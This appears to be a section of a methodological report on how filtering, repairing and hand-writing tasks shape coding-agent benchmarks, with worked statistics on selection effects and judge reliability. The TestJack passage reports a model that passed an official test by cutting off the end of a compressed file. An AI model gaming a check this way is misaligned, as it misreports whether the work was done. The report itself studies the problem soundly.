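Suppose a pool has 1,000 tasks, of which 100 are defective in this way, and an agent passes only 5% of the defective ones. It fails the other 95. How much of its list of failures they make up depends on how well it does on the 900 sound tasks:

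| Pass rate on sound tasks | Sound tasks failed | Defective tasks failed | Defective share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 270 | 95 | 26% |
| 95% | 45 | 95 | 68% |

In general, if d is the defective share of the pool, q the pass rate on defective tasks and p the pass rate on sound ones:

defective share of failures = d(1 − q) / [d(1 − q) + (1 − d)(1 − p)]

Both rows use the same pool. A "hard subset" built from the weaker agent's failures contains mostly sound tasks, while one built from the stronger agent's failures contains mostly broken tasks.

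OpenAI's audit, which found defects in 59.4% of the 138 Verified tasks that o3 had not solved consistently, fits this pattern. In the invented pool, defective tasks make up 59.4% of failures for an agent that passes about 93% of sound tasks. The comparison is rough because o3 had 64 runs at each task and Verified's true defect rate is unknown. OpenAI began the audit after the best Verified score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and it asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or the dataset. The formula implies that the share of failures caused by the dataset grows as models improve, even if nobody changes a task.

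Filtering out easy tasks probably helps only modestly to remove tasks with lenient tests, because *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* found that tests that accept wrong solutions are common at every level of difficulty.

There is similar evidence from outside coding. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models judge conversations. Each item is a pair of conversations, one of which contains a deliberate flaw. The judge has to say which conversation is better, where the flaw is and what type it is. The team gave every item a difficulty rating by fitting a rating model to the results of 21 judges, much as chess ratings are fitted to games.

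The team then labelled a random 120 of the 703 items on which the judges had disagreed. Seventeen had a wrong or ambiguous answer key, and these were concentrated among the hardest items. Tang and colleagues point out that the hardest items are the most useful for comparing strong judges but also the most likely to have a faulty answer key, so cleaning the benchmark can make it harder to tell strong judges apart. They dropped the hardest 5%.

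That cut can't have removed most of the faulty items. Five per cent of the 120 labelled items is six, so about eleven of the seventeen faulty ones must have been below the cut-off. The team removed those by hand, but nobody labelled the other 583 items, and roughly a tenth of those that stayed in may also be faulty. In a second experiment, a small model fine-tuned on the hardest fifth of the items learned less than half as well as one trained on the easier items. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign of faulty labels, although a small model may learn less from hard items even when the labels are correct. The cut made almost no difference to the ranking of judges (the rankings with and without it had a rank correlation of at least 0.997).

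*What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) warns that builders who accept every task that all agents fail, without asking why, can end up rewarding badly specified tasks. It proposes separating unexplained failures from tasks with evidence of real difficulty, and grading the others by effort, measured as the fewest output tokens used in any honest pass. Given one hard task and one manageable task, this measure ranks them correctly about 75% of the time. This is far from perfect, but an honest pass at least shows that a task is possible.

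### When luck looks like difficulty

An agent doesn't always get the same result on the same task. A filter that uses only a few runs to remove tasks the agent can solve will therefore remove some that it solved by luck, and the remaining tasks will look harder than they are.

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 1,000 tasks on any given run. The builders run it three times per task and drop every task it solves all three times, the rule *Longtail-SWE* began with. On average, the agent solves 125 tasks all three times by chance. The other 875 account for 1,125 passes in 2,625 runs, or 43%. If the builders run the agent again on these 875 tasks, it scores 50% on average, because the remaining tasks are no harder than the dropped ones.

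Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When people select cases for an extreme result, part of that result is luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next measurement. In most real pools some tasks really are easier, so the filter has a real effect and a false one. Suppose the agent has a 90% chance on half the tasks and a 50% chance on the other half:

| Measurement | Agent's score |
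|---|---|
| Whole pool | 70% |
| Surviving tasks, in the selection runs | 48% |
| Surviving tasks, in fresh runs | 59% |

The filter appears to make the benchmark 22 points harder, but half of that disappears as soon as anyone runs the agent again.

This matters most when builders publish the selection runs as the filtering agent's score. A new agent of the same ability would then score 11 points higher on the leaderboard, which would look like progress. Dropping tasks that an agent never solves has the opposite effect. In the first example, removing the 125 tasks that the agent failed three times would raise its score in the selection runs to 57%.

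The remedy is to use some runs to select tasks and different runs to score them. *ContextBench* chose tasks from public leaderboards but ran its four models afresh because it needed a record of the code each one read. AutoCodeBench-Lite seems to have reused its selection results. Chou and colleagues report that the tested models together solve 100% of its problems. The selection rule guarantees that figure only for the results used in selection.

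More runs also help. Three runs would discard 12.5% of the tasks that an agent has a 50% chance of solving, while the ten runs in *AutoCodeBench* would discard about 0.1%. Ten runs also make the filter more conservative, because a problem that the model solves 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of being removed.

### How results depend on the filtering model

Fresh runs remove the effect of luck, but the surviving tasks still reflect the strengths and weaknesses of the model that did the filtering. In the *AutoCodeBench* results above, DeepSeek-V3 led o3 by 0.7 points before the easy problems were removed and trailed it by 2.4 points afterward. The filtering model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, comes from the same company as DeepSeek-V3.

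Under the selection-effect formula, the scores imply that the filter dropped at least 29% of the problems. Otherwise, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have had to solve more than 100% of the dropped problems. If the filter dropped 30%, DeepSeek-V3 had solved about 97% of the dropped problems and o3 about 89%, so the filter removed more of DeepSeek-V3's successes than o3's.

This could be because related models find the same problems easy. Chou and colleagues relied on a similar assumption. DeepSeek models had written and checked the problems, and the team hoped that a DeepSeek filter would offset any advantage this gave the company's other models. But the two models that lost most, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and DeepSeek-V3, are the only two in the comparison that don't reason at length before answering. That could also explain their losses, and the data are not enough to separate the two explanations.

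The filtering model also worked less well for less common languages. Claude Opus 4, in its reasoning mode, scored 40.3% on the Python problems and 80.3% on those in Elixir, a much rarer language. Chou and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, the filtering model, was too weak in rare languages to solve the easy problems reliably, so those problems stayed in. This probably explains part of the gap, so the scores don't show that Claude is twice as good at Elixir. It probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, though, because Claude also scored 74.9% in C#, which the team counts as a popular language.

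The most direct test of dependence on the filtering models concerns multiple-choice questions about Taiwan, not coding. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, gave 2,665 questions to seven models and kept the 1,696 that at least one model got wrong. To see whether this treated other models fairly, they repeated the selection with one model left out each time and then scored that model on the result. They report figures for six of the seven:

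| Model | All questions | Set chosen without this model | Set chosen with all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large-675B | 83.9% | 75.4% | 74.6% |
| gemma-4-31B | 73.9% | 61.3% | 59.0% |
| Nemotron-Super-120B | 70.9% | 56.1% | 54.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 70.1% | 56.3% | 53.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.3% | 54.2% | 51.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.2% | 52.9% | 46.9% |

Huang and colleagues compare each left-out model's score with the average of the six models used for selection. Mid-ranked models came within about three points of that average, and the two strongest scored above it, as expected. They conclude that the selection is close to unbiased and preserves the ranking everywhere. The ranking does hold up well, except that Nemotron-Super and Gemma-3 swap places by a fraction of a point.

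Each model, however, scores lower when its own answers help select the questions than when they don't, by 0.8 points for Mistral-Large and 6 points for Llama. Selecting without Llama keeps 1,505 questions. The other 191 are in the published benchmark only because Llama got them wrong while the remaining six models got them right. Llama therefore scores zero on these 191, and a new model would probably answer most of them correctly. Just 17 questions depend on Mistral-Large in this way.

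Huang and colleagues tested one model that was not used for filtering, and its results fit this account. Qwen3.8-27B scored 1.9 points below gemma-4-31B on all the questions, but both scored 59.0% on the published set. A two-point difference between two models could be due to chance. Still, the safest interpretation is that this kind of selection preserves clear rankings and gives models not used for filtering a small advantage over those that were.

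Coding agents could do better or worse. Their results vary more from run to run, which adds the regression effect, and a single repository can supply many tasks that suit one model's usual approach. Benchmark builders who select tasks using several agents' results could easily repeat the experiment, because they already have all the data they need.

### What difficulty filters are good for

The main argument for difficulty filters is cost. The Terminal-Bench study logged 28,801 trials, which cost $105,933 in total, or about $3.70 each. At that price, running an agent five times on 500 tasks that every agent passes would cost more than $9,000, and the results wouldn't show which agent is better.

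Dropping easy tasks widens the gap between agents but doesn't by itself make the comparison more certain. Suppose that out of 1,000 tasks, only agent A solves 60 and only agent B solves 40, so A leads by 2 points with a standard error of about 1 point. Dropping 500 tasks that both agents solve doubles the lead to 4 points, but it also doubles the standard error to about 2. Replacing the dropped tasks with 500 more like those that remain makes the comparison more certain, because the lead stays at 4 points on average while the standard error falls to 1.4.

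Dropping easy tasks also does little to lower the scores of strong agents. If every agent passes 30% of a benchmark's tasks, removing those tasks lowers a score of 50% to 29%, but a score of 95% only to 93%. When Huang and colleagues deleted the questions that every model had answered correctly, the top scores fell by only 0.6 to 3 points. To challenge strong agents, builders have to find or write harder tasks, or filter much more strictly and accept a higher share of defective tasks.

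Those drawbacks are acceptable for comparing agents of similar strength, but less so for estimating how often an agent will succeed at ordinary work, because that work includes easy jobs.

A filter based on agents' results defines "hard" relative to the agents available when it was applied. Huang and colleagues froze their pool of seven models on 24 August 2026, when the models' published scores ranged from 46.9% to 74.6%. By 14 October, 22 of the 108 models on their leaderboard had scored above that range, and the best had reached 91.6%. Part of the difference may be due to the choice of pool, which contained only open-weight models. The questions still separated the models well, but they were no longer hard for the best ones. Huang and colleagues recommend publishing the date and the list of models used for filtering with the benchmark. They also release each question's difficulty data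 so others can redo the selection with newer models.

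## Repairing or writing tasks instead of discarding them

Hard tasks are defective more often than easy ones, so a strict quality filter removes many of the hard tasks in a pool. Builders rarely know what those tasks would have added to the benchmark, because failing a faulty test is poor evidence of an agent's ability. One way to find out is to repair the tasks. If a task works after someone corrects its tests or completes its description, the filter had discarded a usable problem, which agents can now attempt.

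*Longtail-SWE*, released in November 2026, documents this approach in detail. Its 202 tasks come from 129 repositories in 13 languages that other benchmarks rarely cover, such as Haskell, Kotlin and Swift. Suitable pull requests are scarce in these languages, so discarding every faulty candidate could leave a language with almost no tasks.

### From a faulty candidate to a repaired task

The builders collected merged pull requests that each resolved a single issue, then processed them as follows:

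1. Kimi K3, a language model, sorts the candidates by the kind of defect they seem to have. The builders keep well-specified tasks and two kinds that look repairable: those whose tests require a name or value that the description omits, and those whose tests may depend on incidental details of the reference patch.
2. An agent installs the project, corrects tests where necessary and blanks out hints about the implementation in the description. A task continues only if it has a fail-to-pass test and the reference patch passes every graded test.
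3. A solver agent attempts the task.
4. A judge model reads the attempt alongside the description, tests and reference patch, and decides whether the agent or the task was at fault. It also looks for wrong patches that passed.
5. A repair agent changes the tests, adds clarifications below the existing description, or does both. It may not change the reference patch.
6. The builders run the revised tests on the old code and on the reference patch again. If only the tests changed, they re-grade the existing attempts. If the description changed, solvers start afresh.
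7. Steps 3 to 6 repeat until three different judge models have accepted the task.
8. The builders apply their difficulty filter, based on three runs of Qwen 3.8 27B. The tasks it removes form a separate, easier set.
9. After scoring models on the remaining tasks, the builders review the attempts with help from four language models. They repair what they can and drop tasks that they cannot fix without changing the intent.

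The tasks that passed the difficulty selection had needed 4.2 rounds of repair on average, and up to 14.

### Two paths through one pool

The builders compared this procedure with the older one from *SWE-rebench V2* on the same 3,261 candidates. The older procedure keeps only candidates that look well specified, and its installation agent does not correct tests.

| Tasks remaining after | Discard path | Repair path |
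|---|---|---|
| Collection | 3,261 | 3,261 |
| Screening of descriptions and tests | 1,096 | 2,640 |
| Running the tests | 377 | 1,247 |
| Rebuilding the environment | 364 | 1,201 |
| Repair and quality review | 197 | 533 |
| Difficulty selection | 80 | 237 |
| Review after evaluation | 68 | 202 |

The discard path ends at 364 tasks. The three lower figures in its column show how many of those tasks survived the later stages of the repair path, which included repairs. The older procedure would therefore have reached 68 of the tasks in the finished benchmark, and it would have released them unrepaired. When one judge model reviewed the 364 tasks as they stood, it accepted 36. By that standard, discarding alone would leave at most 36 tasks across 13 languages, before any selection for difficulty. The judges also reject many sound tasks, so the number of usable tasks is probably higher.

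Most of the gain came from keeping candidates that the older screening rejects. Among the 1,096 well-specified candidates, the new installation agent raised the number whose tests worked from 377 to 539. The other 708 of the 1,247 came from the two repairable kinds.

The discard path also changes the mix of languages. Of the 377 tasks that passed its test runs, 62 (16%) were in F#, more than in any other language, and two were in Scala. On the repair path, F# and Scala each made up about 6% of tasks. According to the builders' logs, many recovered tasks had tests that would not compile against the old code. In a compiled language, one call to a function that does not exist yet can stop every test in the file from running.

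None of this shows how much discarding tasks would have changed an agent's score. Measuring that requires separate scores for the 68 tasks and the other 134, which the builders do not report. They have released all the attempts, so anyone with a list of the 68 could calculate those scores.

### The same patches under old and repaired tests

Repair left the description unchanged in 63 of the 202 tasks. For each of these, *Longtail-SWE* graded three existing patches from Claude Opus 5.5 and ten from Qwen 3.8 27B under both the old and the repaired tests.

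| Measure on the 63 tasks | Old tests | Repaired tests |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, share of patches that pass | 29.1% | 67.2% |
| Opus 5.5, tasks solved at least once in three attempts | 36.5% | 77.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B, share of patches that pass | 15.2% | 31.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B, tasks solved at least once in ten attempts | 36.5% | 68.3% |

This design isolates the effect of the tests. Neither model attempted the tasks again, so chance differences between attempts cannot explain the change. The task descriptions the models worked from also stayed the same.

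The rise is the net result of loosening some tests and tightening others. One task is to make amoc, an Erlang project, accept descriptions in a second text format. All three Opus patches did this, but the old test also required the project to convert text in the original format, which nobody had requested. All three pass the repaired test. Another task, from the Cardano blockchain's ledger code, is to remove certain definitions throughout the codebase. One Opus patch left five in place and still passed the old tests, which checked only a few types, but it fails the repaired ones.

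The 38-point rise on these 63 tasks does not carry over to the whole benchmark. The other 139 tasks have changed descriptions, so their old patches were written for a different request from the one in the finished task. The 63 tasks also passed every later check, and the sample leaves out tasks that the team failed to repair. A higher pass rate also does not prove that the new tests are correct, as Aggarwal and Hu's control with apparently sound tests showed.

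In the final review, the team used stored attempts from eight model configurations to find faulty tests. If those attempts included the Opus patches, the team may have adjusted some tests to fit the same patches it then re-graded.

### How reliable the judges are

The repair loop depends on the judges' ability to recognise a defect, so the team had two engineers review 65 tasks independently. They flagged 44 and 41 tasks as defective but gave the same verdict on only 40 of the 65 (61.5%). Cohen's kappa measures how far such agreement exceeds chance:

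κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who flagged 44 and 41 tasks at random would agree 54.6% of the time, so κ is (0.615 − 0.546) / (1 − 0.546), or 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The engineers then compared their findings and agreed that 51 tasks were defective and 14 were sound. In most of their disagreements, one had found a defect that the other had missed. The three-judge procedure rejected 49 of the 51 defective tasks but accepted only 7 of the 14 sound ones. Because there were so few sound tasks, their true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 77%.

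The engineers' labels may also contain errors. Their counts imply that both flagged the same 30 tasks and that each missed at least seven of the 51 defects. If they missed defects independently, both would have missed about four more. Those would be among the 14 tasks labeled sound, and some of the seven flags counted as the judges' false alarms would be correct.

Overstrict judges do less harm when the tasks they reject are repaired instead of discarded. A filter that wrongly rejects half the sound tasks loses them, whereas a repair loop mostly wastes computing power on them, though it may also change them needlessly. More worrying, the 65 audited tasks came from several stages of construction, so the audit gives no error rate for the finished benchmark, which the builders say would take a separate audit.

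Five of the nine models on the leaderboard helped build the benchmark. Kimi K3 served as installer, solver, judge and repairer, and Opus 5.5, which came first with 81.5%, assisted in the final review. The repaired descriptions fill gaps that showed up in particular models' attempts, and other models might have needed different clarifications. GPT 6.1 Sol came second with 78.4% without helping, so a model could score well without being involved. But a related model, GPT 6 Sol, did help, and Opus 5.5's three-point lead is small enough that involvement could have decided the order. The builders acknowledge the problem and plan to study it.

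### When a repaired task is still the same task

Correcting the amoc test changed only how the benchmark checks the work, but adding to a task's description changes what the agent knows. For example, the original description of a task from FlexiChains, a Julia package, asked in 68 words for a way to merge two statistical summaries. The repaired description has 401 words and specifies which value to use when both summaries have one, what to return for missing entries and when to issue a warning. The tests already required all this, and neither they nor the reference patch changed, but the agent now has to follow a specification instead of guessing.

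The published scores suggest that changing task descriptions affects results. Opus 5.5 passes 67% of attempts on the 63 tasks with unchanged descriptions and 81.5% on all 202, which implies about 88% on the other 139. Qwen 3.8 27B passes 31% on the unchanged tasks and about 50% on the others. The added text may have made those tasks easier, or they may have been easier to begin with. Some changes make tasks harder, because the installation agent blanked out hints in 56 of the 202 descriptions.

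By contrast, Dan and colleagues never edited a hidden test to match a description when they repaired SWE-Bench Pro. If the reference patch added behaviour that a test checked, the description had to state the behaviour but not how the patch achieved it. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or its reference patch, then had to solve the task from the new description. This policy discards more tasks. The team discarded 33 of the 34 tasks whose main fault was insufficient tests, whereas the Longtail-SWE procedure would have been to try to write better tests. Engineers spent 404 hours on 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours per task.

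The blind check tests whether a description contains enough information, but not whether it contains too much. All eleven systems tested scored between 87.2% and 99.4% on the 642 remaining tasks, so the repaired benchmark is nearly solved.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, propose a useful rule for deciding which tasks to repair. They add a test's requirement to the issue if it concerns behaviour that users would see, but reject the task if the test requires a particular implementation. In one example, the issue reports that a program's help text omits an option, but the test also requires the function that prints the text to return it. Adding that requirement to the issue would make the task one of copying the developer's design instead of fixing a bug.

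Many descriptions cannot meet such a standard. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, 184 of 588 attempts (31%) to add a missing requirement without revealing the solution passed the checks. The model used in the study solved the tasks with successful repairs 2.1 more times out of eight, on average, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed the same. On one task, adding a single sentence raised the number of successes from zero to seven.

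Whether a repaired task still counts as the same task depends on what the score is for. A fuller description improves a test of coding by removing guesswork, but it weakens a test of how well an agent interprets a brief request. Longtail-SWE provides both the original and repaired versions, so users can choose.

### Discarded tasks as training data

Tasks are also discarded from training sets. In reinforcement learning, a model adjusts towards the attempts that pass, so a test that accepts wrong patches rewards bad work. Liu and colleagues started with 21,099 training tasks, of which 17,861 passed the usual check with the reference patch. A judge model then wrote trial patches for these tasks and ran the tests. It found that 30% of the tasks accepted a plausible wrong patch and 17.6% rejected a correct one. The team kept 7,500 tasks, 1,233 of them with rewritten issues.

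To test the selection, the team trained one copy of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the 7,500 curated tasks and another on 7,500 tasks that were mostly rejects, with the same mix of sources. The copy trained on curated tasks scored higher on SWE-bench Verified at all five points where the team compared them. One source had too few rejects, so 657 tasks in the comparison set came from the accepted pool, with their original issue text. This probably narrowed the measured gap.

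The team then repaired rejected tasks instead of replacing them. It strengthened the tests for 4,909 of the 5,351 tasks that had accepted wrong patches, and trained the model on 4,889 of these with either the old or the new tests. The model scored 47.4% on Verified before training. It reached 59.1% after 200 training steps with the new tests, but no more than 55.5% in 350 steps with the old ones. The model therefore seems to have learned something from the discarded tasks even when their tests were weak, and repair made the tasks more useful.

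Most of these comparisons rest on a single training run. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* used three runs per set and also found that audited tasks train better models, by 2.4 points on Verified and 2.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, but it found no detectable benefit from adding tests to catch wrong patches. Its new tests covered only 143 of 512 tasks and caught a quarter of the known wrong patches, so the treatment was much weaker than Liu and colleagues'.

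Both studies concern what a model learns from tasks, not how well the tasks measure the model. Training averages over thousands of tasks, so a few bad ones do limited damage, but in a benchmark of 200 tasks they can determine which agent ranks first.

### Tasks written from scratch

Another option is to write new tasks instead of mining old pull requests. Engineers wrote the 113 tasks in Datacurve's DeepSWE benchmark, along with reference solutions and tests, for 91 existing repositories. None of the changes had been merged, so agents cannot look up or remember an existing fix.

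Writing tasks avoids the main losses of mining, because written tasks don't require a merged pull request, a linked issue or existing tests. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) wrote new descriptions and tests for 242 pieces of work that developers had done with coding agents. In 57.9% of these, the developers' own change touched no test file, so a procedure like SWE-bench's would have discarded it. The paper's method also has filters, including a minimum of 100 changed lines.

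When people write tasks from scratch, much of the selection happens as they choose a repository they know, a change that seems interesting and behaviour they can test. The ideas they pass over are not recorded, so there is no complete candidate pool from which to calculate a retention rate or a selection effect. The benchmark builders' instructions and review rules give some indication of what was left out.

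*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh et al., 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 tasks written by engineers from the freelance network Toptal. The instructions encourage them to combine two kinds of work, such as performance and error handling, because one alone is usually too easy. Reviewers approve a draft before anyone builds the task, and they rejected some submissions because the task or repository was too small. Thirty-nine engineers contributed, but the tasks that remained after a final selection for difficulty against current models came from only 17 of them. A typical task is a 148-word request for a change of about 471 lines.

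Heiner, Niebres and colleagues (2026) based each of the 60 tasks in *sudo L7* on a place where a leading model had failed. That ties the benchmark to the weaknesses of existing models, although the team also runs several agents to check that a task isn't hard for only one of them. For *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026), a multilingual set of coding tasks, reviewers rejected about a quarter of the submissions they examined and balanced the rest by topic and difficulty. That rejection rate is far lower than SWE-bench's, which discarded more than 97% of its pull requests, but the task writers had already done much of the filtering when they chose which tasks to write.

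Tests written by hand can also be faulty. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) examined 2,848 attempts that had passed DeepSWE's tests. For each attempt, an agent looked for requirements in the description that the patch might violate and wrote new tests for them. A new test counted only if the reference solution passed it and a second agent agreed that the description required the behaviour. Some 43.5% of the attempts failed at least one such test, and counting these as failures lowers the overall resolve rate from 45.7% to 25.8%. In one case, the official test checked only that a compressed file was smaller than another, and the model passed by cutting off the end of the file.

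Zhang and colleagues tested reference patches with one block of changes removed. In 36 of the 106 DeepSWE tasks they audited, such an incomplete patch still got full marks. Both results are hard to reconcile with the 0.3% of wrongly accepted patches in Datacurve's own, smaller audit. The two outside teams ran patches and looked specifically for gaps in the tests, so their results are better evidence that the tests are lenient, although the 43.5% still depends on how a language model interpreted each description's requirements.

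Yao and colleagues found lower rates on benchmarks with inherited tests (7.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 29.2% on SWE-Bench Pro). This does not show that hand-written tests are worse, because the DeepSWE attempts came from several models and the others from one, and because a larger task has more requirements for a patch to miss.

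## What is lost when only the final task count is reported

*Longtail-SWE* reports the number of tasks at every stage and releases the easy ones that were set aside, which made it possible to compare discarding tasks with repairing them. Many benchmarks report little more than a final count, such as "500 tasks". A reader can use that count to estimate how much chance affects a score, but needs information about the discarded tasks to estimate how much the filters affect it.

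### What a final count is good for

If an agent resolves a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

At a resolve rate of 80%, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 3.8 points for the 113 tasks in DeepSWE. The 95% margins of error are 3.5 and 7.4 points. The true margins are wider because many tasks share a repository.

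The standard error formula treats the tasks as a random sample from a larger supply. For a filtered benchmark, that supply consists of tasks that would pass the same filters. Doubling the number of tasks cuts the standard error by 29%, but it doesn't change the selection effect if the new tasks go through the same filters. A large benchmark can therefore give a very precise score for an unusual kind of task.

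### How far the pool score could be from the published one

Let ρ be the retention rate, s the agent's score on the retained set and d its score on the discarded set. Then

pool score = ρs + (1 − ρ)d

Builders seldom measure d, but it is always between 0 and 1, so the pool score must lie between ρs and ρs + (1 − ρ).

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 53% of the 500 tasks in the Lite version of *ContextBench*, or 265 tasks. *ContextBench* reports starting from 4,497 candidates, so Claude's results on the other 3,997 are unknown. Its score on the full pool could be anywhere from 5.9% (265 / 4,497), if it failed all of them, to 94.8%, if it passed them all. That range is 89 points wide, while the ordinary 95% margin of error on the 53% is about 4 points either way. The width of the range is always 1 − ρ, where ρ is the share of candidates kept, whatever the agent scores.

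The ranking of the models is just as uncertain. Claude passed 29 more tasks than GPT-5 on the Lite set. The two would tie on the full pool if GPT-5 passed 29 more of the discarded tasks than Claude, a difference of 0.7 percentage points on those tasks.

Claude is very unlikely to score as low as 6% or as high as 95% on the pool, but the counts alone show only that its score lies within that range. Narrowing the range requires further evidence or assumptions.

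### What narrows the range

Knowing how many tasks each stage removed helps a little, but knowing why can help much more. The next table adds information about *ContextBench* one piece at a time.

| Information used | Tasks in the pool | Possible score for Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Pool size and final count | 4,497 | 5.9% to 94.8% |
| 1,397 of the removed tasks were duplicates | 3,100 | 8.5% to 92.4% |
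| Claude would score at least 53% on the tasks dropped for being too easy | 3,100 | 46.8% to 92.4% |

The last row covers 2,236 tasks: the 1,600 that the builders removed when they first selected for difficulty and the 636 that they later left out of Lite. Because the builders favoured tasks that few agents had solved, Claude would probably do better on the ones they left out. This modest assumption raises the lower limit by 38 points. The 364 tasks removed in the manual review stay unknown because the two published accounts of that stage disagree. If some of the supposed duplicates were distinct tasks, as seems likely, the last two ranges are slightly too narrow.

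Knowing why tasks were removed also helps a reader decide which pool matters. Someone who wants to know how an agent does on real bug fixes would exclude duplicates and impossible tasks but restore the easy fixes. A reader can't separate these groups if only the total number of removals is reported.

Some removals reflect the builder more than the task. In *BenchMeUp*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2026) had AI agents build four software-engineering benchmarks from written specifications. The agents found 639 candidates and tried 332 of them. They turned 198 into finished tasks and rejected 134, some because they didn't meet the specification and others because the agents couldn't get them to work. For three of the benchmarks, the researchers also gave the same candidates to a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, which built tasks from 40 of the 96 that the original DeepSeek model had dropped.

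The agents never tried the other 307 candidates, because a benchmark had reached its target of 50 tasks or time had run out. A reader who saw only "639 candidates, 198 tasks" would assume 441 rejections, more than three times the real number. Stating a rule also doesn't guarantee that the builders followed it. In one of the four benchmarks, a later check found six finished tasks that broke the specification's filters, mostly because their projects had too few merged pull requests.

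A reader who knows the attributes of the discarded tasks, such as repository, language and patch size, can reweight the published results to match the pool. This gives an estimate instead of a range, but it assumes that the discarded tasks of each kind were as hard as the retained ones.

The best evidence is an agent's results on a random sample of the discarded tasks. Suppose Claude tried 100 of the 3,997 and passed 70. Its estimated pool score would be 0.111 × 53% + 0.889 × 70%, or about 68%, with a margin of error of 8 points, which would shrink the range from 89 points to 16. Claude's runs on *ContextBench* cost an average of $0.76 per task, so the sample would cost about $76. Sampling is easy for *ContextBench* because its candidates came from finished benchmarks and already had tests, unlike most of the pull requests that SWE-bench discarded.

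### RealSWE's excluded tasks

Kim and colleagues examined the tasks they discarded when they built RealSWE, released in August 2026. To measure how agents cope with short, casual requests, they needed detailed task descriptions that they could cut down piece by piece. They required five kinds of information in a bug report, including the desired behaviour and the steps to reproduce the bug, and three in a feature request. Of 1,229 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, 302 met these requirements. The team added missing details of the software environment to another 101 bug reports and then dropped 22 tasks that failed a quality check.

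It compared the remaining 381 tasks with the 848 it had excluded:

| Measure | Selected | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Resolve rate of DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 63.0% |
| Lines changed by the reference patch, mean | 134 | 94 |
| Lines changed by the reference patch, median | 62 | 38 |
| Repositories | 21 | 23 |
| Effective number of repositories | 13.9 | 11.0 |

The selected tasks were harder and larger. They came from slightly fewer repositories but were spread more evenly across them. Kim and colleagues correctly say that the selected tasks are "not easier, smaller, or concentrated in particular repositories", but in their appendix they conclude that the selection "is therefore not biased". The figures support only the narrower claim that it is not biased towards easy tasks.

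The two groups' scores are good evidence that the selection was biased towards hard tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on the whole pool works out at 60.2%, so selection lowered it by 6.3 points. That is almost as large as the study's main finding, an average drop of 6.4 points when agents received realistic requests. The gap between the groups can't be due to sampling, because together they make up the entire pool. The only source of noise is variation between runs, and the standard deviation over three runs was about 1 point for each group.

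The comparison covers one model, so it can't show whether selection changed the ranking of the seven models in the study. It also doesn't compare the descriptions, so it leaves out the property that Kim and colleagues selected for.

Kim and colleagues also explain why they left out DeepSWE. Only 19 of its 113 tasks met their requirements, and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved none of the 19, even with the original descriptions. Including them would have lowered the model's score from 53.9% to 51.3%. Leaving them out was reasonable for this study, because an agent that fails a task with the full description cannot do worse with a shorter one. But the exclusion is a filter based on a model's results, and a reader who saw only "381 tasks" would not know about it.

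### Why the paired comparison is still valid

The bias towards hard tasks does not undermine RealSWE's main result, because each model attempted the same 381 tasks with both wordings. The repository, reference patch and tests stayed the same, so a task's difficulty counted equally towards both scores. When the team added environment details to 101 bug reports, it added them to the original descriptions too. Filtering can lower both scores, but it can't make one wording look worse than the other on the tasks that remain. If the team had given short requests for the 381 selected tasks and long ones for the 848 excluded tasks, it would have mistaken the 9-point difference in difficulty for an effect of wording.

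To test for an effect, Kim and colleagues counted a task as resolved if at least two of three runs passed. They then used McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks whose outcome differed between the two wordings. For instance, if 40 tasks went from pass to fail and 10 went from fail to pass, the net loss would be 30 of 381 tasks, or 7.9 percentage points. The test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if each change were equally likely to go either way.

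The result may not hold for the whole pool. For each task, let w be the result with the realistic request minus the result with the original. By the same algebra as for two agents, the average effect on the retained set differs from the average on the pool by Cov(w, k) / ρ, which is zero only if the effect of wording is uncorrelated with being kept. In RealSWE, the two are probably related. Resolve rates fell by 9.1 points on bug fixes but only 3.7 on feature requests, which make up half of the selected tasks, so the average depends on the mix of task types. In addition, many excluded tasks already had sparse descriptions, and rewording lowers resolve rates less when there is less detail to remove.

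### An itemised record of removals

Huang and colleagues published one of the most complete accounts of discarded items, although theirs is not a coding benchmark. Besides the questions about everyday Taiwan described earlier, OpenTWBench includes a much larger set of multiple-choice questions taken from fifteen years of Taiwan's national examinations. The record gives a count for each reason:

| Step | Questions |
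|---|---|
| Extracted from exam papers | 629,343 |
| Reprints of earlier questions | −265,736 |
| In English | −70,386 |
| Not four options | −14,779 |
| Need a figure that is missing from the text | −6,113 |
| Voided by the examiners | −5,430 |
| Eight other reasons | −11,045 |
| Published | 255,854 |

The numbers add up exactly, and readers can choose which total to use when calculating the share of questions kept. The team kept 41% of all the questions it extracted, but 70% of the distinct ones.

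The record also shows that filters can remove valid questions or keep flawed ones, and that wrongful removals are much easier to find. Early versions of the English-language filter deleted 18,634 valid medical questions because their answer options contained English terms. A loose search for the character meaning "figure" also removed questions about classifying library books, because the word for books contains the same character. The team could find these errors by reading what the filters had removed.

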